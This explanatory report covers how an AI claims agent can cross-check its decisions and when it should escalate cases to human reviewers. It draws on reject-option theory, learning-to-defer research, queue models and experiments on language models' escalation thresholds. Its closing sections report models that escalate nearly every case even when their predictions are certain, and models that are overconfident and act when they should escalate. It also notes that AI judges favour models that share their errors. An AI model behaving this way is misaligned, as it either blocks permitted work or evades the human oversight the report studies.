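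An agent can check its inputs, such as an earnings record, or its conclusion, for example by seeing whether a second method also rates a claim as suspicious. Checking inputs can catch a false record before the agent relies on it, but not bad reasoning from true records. Checking the conclusion can catch bad reasoning, though a second method that uses the same false record is likely to make the same mistake. Police officers who look for other evidence before acting on a face-search match are checking a conclusion.

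The two kinds of check can work together. Suppose the agent first asks employers about the earnings records behind its flags, and their answers expose 90% of the faulty ones without clearing any fraudulent claims. That leaves about 25 of the 245 wrong flags that rest on faulty records. The second source confirms these and about 25 of the other 245 wrong flags, which brings the total number of wrong flags back to about 49.

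Two databases are not independent if both take their figures from the same employer's return, so the operator has to trace each record to its origin. The second source also has to contain the information the decision requires. An accurate annual tax record can provide little information about a person's income in a particular fortnight. Australia's Robodebt scheme did not account for this difference when it calculated welfare debts.

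### Requiring all, any or most sources to agree

An operator can have the agent hold payment on a claim when every source flags it, when a majority do, or when any one does. The table below shows each rule's results for the claims example, assuming that the operator consults independent sources on all 10,000 claims and that a third source has the same error rates as the second.

| Rule for holding payment | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Frauds missed | Share of flags that are right |
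|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 180 | 490 | 20 | 27% |
| Both of two | 144 | 49 | 56 | 75% |
| Either of two | 196 | 1,421 | 4 | 12% |
| All of three | 115 | 5 | 85 | 96% |
| Majority of three | 186 | 186 | 14 | 50% |
| Any of three | 199 | 2,259 | 1 | 8% |

Requiring sources to agree before a hold reduces false positives but adds false negatives, and letting any one source trigger a hold does the reverse. How a rule is labeled depends on which action it governs. If both sources had to clear a claim before the agent paid it, either source could block payment, so the results in the "either of two" row would apply.

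A majority vote among three sources can reduce both kinds of error. Böttcher and colleagues found this in their calculations for independent tests of equal accuracy. In the example, the vote produces fewer wrong flags and fewer missed frauds than the agent alone. This advantage depends on independence, because two sources with a shared fault can outvote a third that is right.

Compared with the agent alone, the "both of two" rule prevents 441 wrongly held payments a day but lets through 36 more frauds. Leaving aside the cost of the check, the rule is worthwhile if a missed fraud costs less than about 12 times as much as a wrongly held payment. If half of the wrong flags are based on a shared faulty record, the break-even point falls to about six times.

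### A second language model as the checker

Asking another language model to check an agent's answer is cheap and fast, but it works only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did accurate models, even those from different companies.

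When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, shared mistakes counted as correct, so the marking overstated the accuracy of weaker models. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. A check is therefore not independent just because a different model does it.

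Later research expresses the overlap as an effective number of independent models. For n models whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the formula is:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families about the logical relationship between two sentences. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to no more than 2.6. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested models that judged which of two answers was better. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel to check product labels for online shops, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) concerns rough numerical estimates.

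| Source | What the effective number covers | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 configurations | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 open-weight models, 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 leading models | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 30 answers from different models | 0.59 | 1.65 |

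These numbers measure how much evidence the votes contain, not how accurate a majority will be. Majority votes have had mixed results. When Kohli's nine models were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time, but if their votes had been independent, they would almost never have been wrong when unanimous. The best single model matched or beat the panel. Some of the "errors" may reflect disputed answers, since people disagreed on many of the questions, but shared difficulty explained only a minority of the shortfall. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best model scored 90.5%. The *SynthAVE* panel, however, beat all of its members.

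The three leading models in the table, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, come from different companies, and each was right about 92% of the time. If two models are each wrong in 8% of cases and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, the second is also wrong in about 60% of the cases that the first gets wrong (0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92). The second model would catch about 40% of the first's mistakes, while a checker with the same accuracy but independent errors would catch 92%.

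A less similar model isn't necessarily a better checker. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and smaller open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download, but the smaller models were right only 66% of the time. On these figures, a smaller model would catch about 55% of a leading model's mistakes but would also dispute a third of its correct answers, compared with fewer than 4% for the leading checker.

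The overlap varies between tasks and pairs of models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, but it measured how far responses drifted, not their accuracy. If similarity keeps rising with capability, newer models may make fewer mistakes while a second model catches a smaller share of those that remain. *Three Ceilings* (2026), a theoretical model of markets for expert services, assumes that progress removes individual errors faster than shared ones.

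Repeating the question to the same model is an even weaker check. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) used eight configurations of GPT-4o to sort parliamentary questions by topic. All eight agreed on 908 of 1,199 questions, but their shared label differed from the human coders' label on 191 of those.

Changing the method can help more than changing the wording. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) studies models that translate program descriptions into formal specifications. Using two different formal languages instead of one reduced the rate at which specifications matched but were wrong from 25.2% to 21.9% on one set of tasks and from 10.1% to 5.7% on another. *Theoria* (2026) compared three ways of checking reasoning. At least one of them made an error on 15 problems, but all three made errors on only two.

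That result is an upper limit, because the operator still has to know which method to believe. In the Colombian law test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote picked the right answer far less often.

Operators therefore need some cases with trusted answers to find out whether a checker works. Measuring how often models disagree is not enough, because votes can become less correlated even as the majority becomes less reliable. Hossain and colleagues found this when they simulated a weakness that affected only some of their judges. Their adaptive methods needed about 100 trusted labels.

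### Databases, sensors and documents

A second model that sees only the claim file can reassess the evidence in it, but it cannot establish whether the claimant lost a job last week. A payroll database or a dated letter from the employer may record that fact. Independent sources can also be wrong. A clerk may enter the wrong figure, a claimant may forge a letter, and in other settings ice may block two sensors at once. But these errors do not come from a language model's training, so they are less likely to coincide with the agent's errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* likewise concludes that reliability has to come from better models or from grounding answers in sources, not from consensus.

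A language model that compares the claim with the letter can misread the letter. For a figure such as monthly earnings, ordinary software can compare the two numbers without this risk. A second model is more useful for questions that can't be checked against a record, such as whether a written explanation is consistent with the rest of the file.

### Cost, delay and disagreement

If the agent holds payment only when both sources flag a claim, it needs to consult the second source only about the 670 claims it flags itself. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* makes the same argument for following a cheap medical test with a more expensive one. Letting either source trigger a hold requires also checking the 9,330 unflagged claims. This finds 16 of the 20 frauds that the agent missed but adds 931 wrong flags.

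Checking in sequence saves money but takes longer. If employers take a week to reply and the agent holds payment in the meantime, all 490 wrongly flagged claimants wait a week, including the 441 whom the check clears. Paying first spares them the wait, but the money may be hard to recover from the 180 fraudulent claimants. The agent could also send slow queries as soon as a claim arrives, but many of them would turn out to be unnecessary.

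When two equally reliable sources disagree, the operator knows that something is wrong but not which source to believe. Knowing that something is wrong can be enough to prevent an accident, but only if the software compares its sensors. The original flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX did not. If the sources' error rates are known, the agent can also calculate a probability. In the claims example, the second source fails to confirm 477 flags, of which 36 are correct, so the probability of fraud for an unconfirmed flag is 7.5%, as calculated earlier.

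The agent should then act according to the harm each option can cause. Stopping is safe for a bank transfer that can wait an hour, but for a benefit claim it means holding someone's income. A safe default is an action chosen in advance to limit the damage if the agent cannot resolve the conflict. For the benefit claim, it might be to pay now and check later. With the earlier threshold of 20%, paying also has the lower expected harm. If a missed fraud did 20 times as much harm as a wrongly held payment, the threshold would be just under 5%, and the agent should hold or escalate. Escalating all 477 cases would take reviewers about 80 hours a day at ten minutes each.

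If the second source doesn't answer, the agent should not treat the silence as confirmation or as disagreement. If replies are equally likely to be missing for honest and fraudulent claims, silence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability of fraud stays at 27%. If fraudulent claimants more often name employers who do not exist, silence is evidence of fraud, and the operator can estimate its likelihood ratio from past cases.

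## When a case should go to a person: the theory

An agent that is unsure about a case can hand it to a reviewer, but review takes time and the reviewer can also be wrong. Whether escalating is worthwhile depends on how likely the agent and the reviewer each are to be right, and on how the burden of review compares with the harm from an error.

### Chow's rule and the escalation threshold

The theory began with pattern-recognition systems that could reject a case instead of classifying it. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for when to reject. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a general form of the rule, which is to reject a case when the expected loss from answering is at least as large as the loss from rejecting it. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0.2 for a rejection, the system should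 answer only when its chance of being right is above 80%.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) shows that this produces two thresholds for a yes-or-no question. The machine answers yes if the probability of yes is above 80%, no if it is below 20%, and rejects everything in between. Rejection is never worthwhile if it costs more than 0.5, because the likelier answer is right at least half the time.

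Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from the share of cases rejected at each threshold. Suppose raising the threshold from 80% to 82% makes an agent reject another 500 cases. The agent has about a 19% chance of being wrong on each, so the change removes about 95 errors. The operator can work this out without knowing any outcomes, but only if the agent's probabilities are correct.

Chow's rule puts a fixed price on rejection, which suits a reviewer who is always right. To allow for reviewers' mistakes, let p be the probability that the agent's decision on a case is right (not, as before, the probability of fraud), and h the probability that the reviewer's decision would be right. L is the cost of an error and c the cost of a review. Then:

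expected cost of acting = (1 − p) × L

expected cost of escalating = c + (1 − h) × L

Escalating is cheaper when:

p < h − c/L

If a review costs 5% as much as an error, an agent should hand a case to a perfect reviewer when the agent's chance of being right is below 95%. This threshold falls to 85% for a reviewer who is right 90% of the time and to 65% for one who is right 70% of the time. An agent with an 80% chance of being right should therefore hand the case to the 90% reviewer, but keep it if only the 70% reviewer is available.

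Higher stakes justify more expensive reviews, because c/L shrinks as L grows. But the threshold never rises above h, so high stakes alone do not make a weak reviewer worth consulting. A reviewer who confirms whatever the agent proposes has the same accuracy as the agent, so escalating to that person costs c without improving accuracy.

### How miscalibration moves the threshold

An overconfident agent acts as if its threshold were set too low. If the right threshold is 85% and the agent's estimate of its odds of being right is twice the real odds, it keeps all the cases in which its real chance of being right is between 74% and 85%. When that chance is 80%, acting has an expected loss of 0.20L, while escalating to a reviewer who is right 90% of the time has an expected loss of 0.15L, including the review. An underconfident agent takes up reviewers' time with cases that it could have settled.

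The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns against applying Chow's rule to confidence scores that are only estimates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that a single threshold doesn't give the best balance between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate. It proposes a separate threshold for each class and reports better results on satellite and aerial images. For the claims agent, this would mean one threshold for judging a claim fraudulent and another for judging it honest. An operator could get much the same effect by recalibrating the agent's confidence separately for each conclusion.

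The accuracy of the estimates matters most near the threshold. With a threshold of 85%, the agent acts whether its decision has a 90% or a 97% chance of being right. An operator with few labelled cases should therefore use them to check scores near the threshold.

Doku (2026) proves in *The Confidence Gate Theorem* that raising the confidence threshold improves an agent's accuracy on the cases it keeps only if the agent is, on average, no more accurate on the cases each increase removes than on those that remain. Suppose an agent is right on 90 of 100 cases scored between 70% and 80%, but on only 85 of 100 cases scored above 80%. Raising the threshold from 70% to 80% lowers its accuracy on the cases it keeps from 87.5% to 85%, because the cases sent to reviewers are the ones it gets right more often.

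Doku tested when confidence scores fail, using data on film ratings, online shopping and hospital patients. The scores worked well when the uncertainty came from missing data, as with a new user who had rated few films, but failed when the world had changed since training. A score based on the number of past observations then did no better than rejecting cases at random, because a long record raised the score even when the behaviour it recorded was outdated. Scores based on recent data or on disagreement between several models helped, but did not fully solve the problem. An operator can check for this failure by plotting accuracy against the confidence threshold on recent cases with known outcomes.

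### Learning to defer

An agent's uncertainty indicates where it is weak, but not whether a reviewer would do better. Suppose the claims agent decides 60% of self-employed claims correctly and caseworkers decide 55% correctly, while for disputed addresses the agent is right 90% of the time and caseworkers 99%. With a review cost of 0.05L, the agent should escalate self-employed claims when its chance of being right is below 50%, and disputed addresses when it is below 94%. It should therefore keep the self-employed claims, even though it finds them harder, and escalate the disputed addresses, whereas a rule based on uncertainty alone would do the reverse.

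In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) used the term "learning to defer" for training the hand-over rule on the accuracy of the whole system, including the person. In their example, a model is poor at detecting unpigmented melanoma but the doctor is even worse, so the model should make the prediction despite its uncertainty. They prove that the older approach, learning to reject, is a special case in which the person's expected loss is the same for every input.

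They also considered biased reviewers. If a reviewer makes more mistakes about one group, a system trained this way can escalate fewer of that group's cases. This may reduce unequal error rates, but it also gives that group less human review. In experiments, deferring models improved accuracy or fairness even with biased or inconsistent reviewers. The reviewers were simulated because real records of such decisions are hard to obtain and evaluate.

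Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, turned the idea into a standard training method. The model treats "hand over" as one more possible answer and divides a total of 100% among all the answers. For each training case, the loss is:

loss = −log(share given to the right answer) − log(share given to "hand over")

The second term applies only if the person got that case right, so training raises the share for "hand over" on the kinds of case that the person handles well. The best possible model under this loss provably hands over exactly when the person is at least as likely to be right as the model. For example, if the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right and the person has an 80% chance, the shares are 33% for that answer and 44% for handing over.

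Mozannar and Sontag train the model and the hand-over rule together, which helps when the model is too simple to handle every kind of case. In their example, the person classifies one of two groups of cases perfectly. A model trained alone is fitted to both groups and does badly on each, whereas joint training lets it fit only the group the person doesn't cover. The method needs only a sample of the person's past decisions alongside the correct answers. But an operator who replaces or retrains the reviewers may have to train the agent again.

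Adding more reviewers makes training harder, although the ideal rule is still simply to compare the model's best answer with the reviewer most likely to be right. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* that dividing one total among all answers and reviewers causes problems. With ten reviewers who are each right 80% of the time, the shares in the previous example fall to 7% for the model's best answer and 9% for each reviewer. The order is still correct, but a small error can now reverse it. Training also gives the most weight to cases that many reviewers get right, which are usually the easy ones. One attempted fix rewards only the top-scoring reviewer who was right, but this can teach the system to ignore a specialist whose skill is rarely needed. Montreuil and colleagues instead estimate each reviewer's accuracy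 separately, and theirs was the only method in their comparison that remained stable as they added reviewers.

No training method can fully account for what only the person sees. Suppose a set of claims looks identical to the agent, which is right on 80% of them. Half of the claimants have sent a letter that only the caseworker can read. The caseworker is always right when there is a letter and right half the time when there isn't, which averages 75%. A rule that compares these averages never escalates, so the system is right 80% of the time. Sending only the claims with letters would raise this to 90%, but the agent cannot tell which those are. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a loss of this kind is unavoidable whenever the hidden information changes who is more likely to be right. They also note that a rule detailed enough to predict the person's every success might make the person unnecessary.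 In this example, the practical remedy is to record that a letter has arrived, even if the agent cannot read it.

### Reviewers whose accuracy changes

Most of this theory treats h as fixed, but people tire. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. If h took those values, and a review cost 5% as much as an error, the escalation threshold should drop from 78% to 67% by late morning.

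Mou and colleagues trained systems that take account of the time and the reviewer's recent record. In tests on everyday images, with simulated reviewers whose accuracy followed that of three real people, these systems raised overall accuracy by 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points compared with a system that ignored time. With the three people's actual answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the smallest could be due to chance. On chest X-rays, AUC rose from 0.79 to 0.84, but the reviewer was again simulated, and the experimenters had exaggerated the fatigue to make the methods easier to compare.

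Most of the benefit came from the regular pattern over time. On the everyday images, removing all feedback about the reviewer's recent answers lowered performance by at most 0.4 points. An operator who knows when reviewers tire could therefore get much of the gain by changing the threshold on a fixed schedule. Scheduling more breaks would address the fatigue itself. Lowering the threshold leaves more cases to the agent just when its reviewers are least able to catch its errors. Mou and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend that experts keep the power to override the system. They also warn that employers could use the accuracy records to monitor individual workers.

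The rule for handing over cases can change how well people review them. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found that three common methods for choosing which cases to hand over select rare kinds of case far more often than common ones. In a set of chest X-rays where the rarer class made up about 3% of the training images, the methods handed over 10% of all images but 38% to 48% of that class. Reviewers may then see long runs of similar cases.

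To test the effect on people, Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 online participants to sort 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. Some saw an even mix, while for others 90% of the pictures belonged to one class. Participants correctly identified 72% of smooth galaxies in the even mix, 62% when most galaxies were smooth, and 79% when most were non-smooth. This may be because people expect a rough balance and begin to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row. An exploratory analysis of the answers fits this explanation.

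Earlier research on visual search, including airport screening, found that people make the opposite error and miss things they rarely see. The galaxy participants were not experts and had no feedback, so their results may not apply to caseworkers. In the claims example, 73% of the flagged claims are honest. Reviewers might grow uneasy about clearing so many and hold too many honest claims, or they might get used to clearing claims and overlook fraud. Either way, if an operator measures h on an evenly mixed test, the figure may not apply to daily work. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers that the mix may be uneven.

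### Queues and the cost of delay

A review takes the reviewer's working time plus the time that the case spends waiting. In the simplest model of a queue, one reviewer handles cases that arrive at random, and review times also vary at random. The average turnaround, in hours, is:

turnaround = 1 / (cases the reviewer can handle per hour − cases arriving per hour)

For a reviewer who can handle six cases an hour, the results are:

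| Arrivals per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average turnaround | Total delay that one extra case adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 50% | 20 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 4.8 | 80% | 50 minutes | 4 hours |
| 5.4 | 90% | 100 minutes | 17 hours |
| 5.7 | 95% | 200 minutes | 67 hours |

Going from 4.8 to 5.7 arrivals an hour adds less than a fifth to the workload but quadruples the average turnaround. The last column includes the delay to other cases. At 5.7 arrivals an hour, an extra case spends 200 minutes in the system and adds more than 60 hours to the combined wait of later cases.

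The escalation rule can include delay as part of the cost of review:

p < h − (c + cost of delay) / L

Suppose the reviewer is right 90% of the time, a review costs 0.05L and each hour of delay costs 0.03L. If we count only the escalated case's own turnaround, the threshold is 82.5% at 4.8 arrivals an hour and 75% at 5.7. If we also count the delay to other cases, the threshold falls to about 72% at 4.8 arrivals an hour. At 5.7, the total delay from one more escalation costs twice as much as an error, so no escalation is worthwhile until the load falls. An agent that counts only each case's own delay will keep adding to the queue.

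Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out the best policy for a language model that shares a limited pool of experts. They prove that the model should escalate a question when its accuracy at the stated confidence is below a threshold, which falls as the queue grows. In their experiments, the penalty is 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 per round for each waiting case. A new question arrives every round, but the experts finish a review in only 35% of rounds. For the final round, when no more questions will come, their formulas give a threshold of 69% if the queue is empty, 44% if three cases are waiting and 9% if seven are. The threshold is lower if more questions are still to come.

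With a long queue, an agent following this policy acts on answers that are more likely wrong than right. This minimises the total loss in the model, where all errors are equally bad and experts never make mistakes. For an agent that can cause serious harm, slowing the intake of cases or choosing a harmless default when the queue is full would be safer. Such a default limits the damage from a shortage of reviewers, which a falling threshold would pass on to the people affected by the decisions.

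The experiments also show how much the policy depends on calibration. Saketos and colleagues measured a model's confidence by generating 20 answers to each question and counting how many agreed. The count was a useful guide to accuracy on two sets of mathematics questions but nearly useless on medical exam questions, where the two models tested were right only 79% and 68% of the time even when all 20 answers agreed. On the medical questions, a policy that treated the count as a calibrated probability had 20 to 65 times as much extra loss, relative to the ideal policy, as the best learning method.

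The queue model shows why staffing for the average workload is risky. The 670 flagged claims in the example need 112 hours of review a day, which 15 people working 7.5 hours each can just cover if they are busy 99% of the time. If the claims arrive at random over the working day and the reviewers share one queue, the long-run average turnaround is about 97 minutes. With 18 reviewers, it is 11 minutes. The extra capacity is idle for much of the day, but it limits the backlog when many claims arrive at once.

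An operator that cannot hire more reviewers can treat the number of reviews as fixed, instead of their price. It should then escalate the cases where review has the largest expected gain, (h − p) × L. These may not be the cases in which the agent is least certain, especially if some errors do much more harm than others.

### Approval first or action first

Delay matters less if the agent can act immediately and a person can undo the action later. Let r be the share of an error's harm that remains after the reversal, and D the cost of making the action wait for approval. If a later review is as accurate and costs as much as an earlier one, approval before action is better when:

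(1 − p) × r × L > D

Suppose the agent is right 95% of the time, an error costs £1,000 and waiting for approval costs £10. If nothing can be undone, acting first has an expected cost of £50, so the agent should wait. If reversing the action removes 90% of the harm, the expected cost is £5, and the agent should act first. Acting first and waiting cost the same when 20% of the harm is irreversible.

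The value of r depends on the action and how soon it is reviewed. A website can restore a deleted comment, but few people may read it a week later. A bank may be able to recall a transfer within the hour but not the next day. A late benefit payment does not undo an eviction. A long review queue can turn a reversible action into an irreversible one, so an operator who relies on later review needs to set a deadline for it.

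Waiting for review also harms honest benefit claimants. Suppose the wait costs an honest claimant £10 on average, and paying a fraudulent claim before review loses £50 that the department cannot recover. Paying first is then better if the probability of fraud is below about 17%. In the middle band of the claims example, 9.3% of claims are fraudulent, so holding payment during the review costs an average of £9 per claim and paying first costs less than £5. In the top band, 58.8% are fraudulent, so holding costs £4 and paying first costs £29. The agent should therefore pay claims in the middle band while reviewers check them, and hold payment on claims in the top band until they have been reviewed.

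An operator can often make an action easier to reverse, for example by keeping deleted records for a month, releasing a large transfer in stages or paying a claimant part of the money during a review. These measures reduce r, so the agent can act in more cases without waiting for approval.

### Random audits

If each error does little harm, reviewing every action may cost more than it saves. The operator can instead check a random sample to find out how often the agent is wrong. The chance of seeing at least one error in n cases is:

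1 − (1 − error rate)^n

With an error rate of 1%, it takes 299 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. As a rule of thumb, the required number is three divided by the error rate:

| Error rate | Cases needed for a 95% chance of seeing an error |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If an audit of 299 cases finds no errors, the operator can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. If auditors recognise only 80% of the errors they see, they must find none in 373 cases to give the same confidence.

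Audits catch errors slowly. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions a day with an error rate of 1%, and auditors check 100 of them a day. After three days, the agent has made about 300 errors, and the auditors, having checked 300 decisions, may have found only one or two. That delay can be acceptable for small overpayments, which the operator can correct afterwards, but not for actions that could kill someone.

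Audits are still necessary when people review every escalated case, because those reviews don't cover the cases the agent decided itself. Saketos and colleagues show how this gap can mislead an agent that learns from its reviewers. If a few early reviews happen to make one type of case look safe, the agent stops escalating it and never gets the evidence that would correct the mistake. They solve this by using an accuracy estimate at the low end of what the evidence supports, so the agent keeps escalating a type of case until enough reviews have shown it to be safe. A random audit also supplies the missing evidence, and it can detect later changes in accuracy, which matters because their method assumes that accuracy stays constant.

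In the claims example, the lowest band contains 9,330 claims a day, of which 20 are fraudulent. Auditors would need to check about 1,400 of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one fraud, which would take more than 230 hours. If they checked 1% of the band each day, which takes about 16 hours, the audit would take around 15 days.

### The claims example with human review

Suppose reviewers spend 112 hours examining all 670 flagged claims. If they clear 80% of the wrong flags and keep 95% of the right ones, 98 honest claims stay held instead of 490. They also clear 9 fraudulent claims by mistake, so the system misses 29 frauds instead of 20. If they spend the same time but clear only 30% of the wrong flags, perhaps because automation bias leads them to accept most of the agent's flags, 343 honest claims stay held.

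The table compares these results with the earlier corrections. Costs are in units of one wrongly held payment and leave out staff time, delay and the price of consulting a second source.

| Arrangement | Honest claims held | Frauds missed | Review hours | Cost if a missed fraud costs 4 | Cost if a missed fraud costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 490 | 20 | 0 | 570 | 890 |
| Raised threshold | 98 | 60 | 0 | 338 | 1,298 |
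| Independent cross-check of flags | 49 | 56 | 0 | 273 | 1,169 |
| Review, 80% of wrong flags cleared | 98 | 29 | 112 | 214 | 678 |
| Review, 30% of wrong flags cleared | 343 | 29 | 112 | 459 | 923 |
| Cross-check, then review of confirmed flags | 10 | 63 | 32 | 262 | 1,270 |

Good review has the lowest cost in both columns. It leaves as many honest claims held as the raised threshold does, but misses about half as many frauds. Weak review does worse than raising the threshold if a missed fraud costs 4, and worse than no review if it costs 20. When the cost is 20, reviewers save less by clearing 147 honest claims than they lose by letting 9 frauds through.

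The operator does not have to send every flag to a person. Suppose a review costs 0.1, a tenth as much as a wrongly held payment, and a missed fraud costs 4. If q is the probability of fraud, paying without review has an expected cost of 4q and holding without review costs 1 − q. For the good reviewers, the expected cost is:

0.1 + q × 5% × 4 + (1 − q) × 20% = 0.3

This is the same for every claim if the reviewers are equally accurate at all scores. The agent should therefore pay if the probability of fraud is below 7.5%, hold if it is above 70% and escalate everything in between. Both flagged bands, at 9.3% and 58.8%, should go to a reviewer. The weak reviewers are worth consulting only between about 18% and 40%. Neither band falls in that range, so with those reviewers the agent should pay the middle band, hold the top one and escalate nothing, which is the same as raising the threshold.

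These limits also depend on recalibration. Before correction, the agent gives the claims in the top band an 88.6% probability of fraud, so it would hold all 238 without review. That includes 98 honest claims, most of which good reviewers could clear.

If each review costs 0.1, good review of every flag costs 281 in total, while the cross-check costs 273 plus the price of the second source. The two methods are therefore about equal for this operator, and the choice depends on whether it is easier to find reviewers who clear 80% of the wrong flags or a source that does not share the agent's errors. If the operator uses both in sequence, reviewers see only the 193 flags that the second source confirms, and their work falls from 112 hours to 32. Only 10 honest claims stay held, but 63 frauds get through. This result also requires that the reviewers do not share the second source's errors, as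 they might if they relied on the same earnings record.

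## Tests of language models that must act or escalate

Language model agents usually don't output their escalation threshold or their chance of being right, so researchers have to infer both from many decisions to act or escalate.

### An experiment with recorded human decisions

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models, two from each of four families. The models predicted whether a hotel guest had kept a booking, whether a lender had approved a loan, whether crowd workers had labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer had rated higher. The cases came from large datasets of real decisions, so the researchers knew the answers.

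Each test had two turns. The model first read the case and made a prediction with a one-sentence reason. It then saw its own prediction and chose to implement it or escalate. In most runs, the case came with an accuracy figure from a simple statistical model, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. The researchers then plotted escalation against these figures. They defined a model's implicit threshold as the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time:

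| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

A threshold above 100%, which comes from extending the fitted line, means that the model would escalate most cases even if its predictions were certain to be right. If a wrong decision is four times as bad as an escalation, the best threshold is 75%, and no model's threshold was within five points of that. Thresholds did not consistently rise or fall with model size. The larger Qwen model had a higher threshold than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini had a much lower threshold than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

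The researchers then left out the accuracy figure and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of accuracy. Models were overconfident in 201 (66%) of the 304 combinations of model and type of case. This method assumes that removing the figure changes a model's estimate but not its threshold, which the researchers could not check in this experiment.

GPT-5-mini's offsetting errors, described earlier, came from different tasks. It underestimated its accuracy most on a group of loan applications and overestimated it most on a group of Wikipedia comments. An operator using it for both tasks would pay for unnecessary loan reviews and miss moderation errors. Raising or lowering all its estimates would make them more accurate for one task and less accurate for the other.

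The experiment treats the recorded human decision as correct, but a loan approval doesn't show that the borrower repaid, and crowd workers can mislabel a comment. This assumption also makes the person who receives an escalated case right by definition. Real reviewers make mistakes, so the best threshold would be lower than 75% in practice. Every task had two possible answers and fixed, known costs. The models are also older than the current frontier, so the individual thresholds are less useful to an operator today than the finding that they differ so much.

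### Stating the costs and training on them

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tried to move two of the models towards the 75% threshold. They told the model that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, allowed it more reasoning before it decided, or did both. The table shows how often it made the choice with the lower expected cost:

| Correction | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
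| Stating the cost ratio | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Reasoning alone made Qwen's predictions more accurate, but the model also escalated less, so its choices were no better overall. Even with both corrections, GPT-5-mini chose wrongly about one time in eight, although it had the accuracy figure and the cost ratio and only had to multiply.

Fine-tuning came closer. The researchers used worked examples to train Qwen3.5-9B to convert the accuracy figure into an error rate, multiply it by the cost ratio and escalate if the result is above 1. For instance, 70% accuracy and a ratio of four give 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so the model should escalate. The trained model scored between 98.3% and 100% on all four tasks, including the film task, which it had not seen in training.

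Without the accuracy figure, its score fell to about 84% on the two tasks tested. It still did the arithmetic correctly but made up the accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. At most of the cost ratios tested, the guess makes little difference. If an error costs 20 times as much as escalating, the threshold is 95%, and any figure in that range leads to escalation. At a ratio of four, where the threshold is 75%, the guess matters, and the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

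The fine-tuning taught the model to use an accuracy estimate but gave it no way to produce one, and in deployment an operator may have none to supply. The figures in the experiment summarised many past cases with known outcomes. A benefits agency has no such record for a new type of claim, and an unusual claim may not belong to any group the agency has measured. Where a reliable figure does exist, ordinary software can do the multiplication without a trained model.

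### Thresholds stated in the prompt

Operators could also write the threshold itself into the prompt. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Moon prompted the models to decline a factual question if their chance of being right was below a stated threshold.

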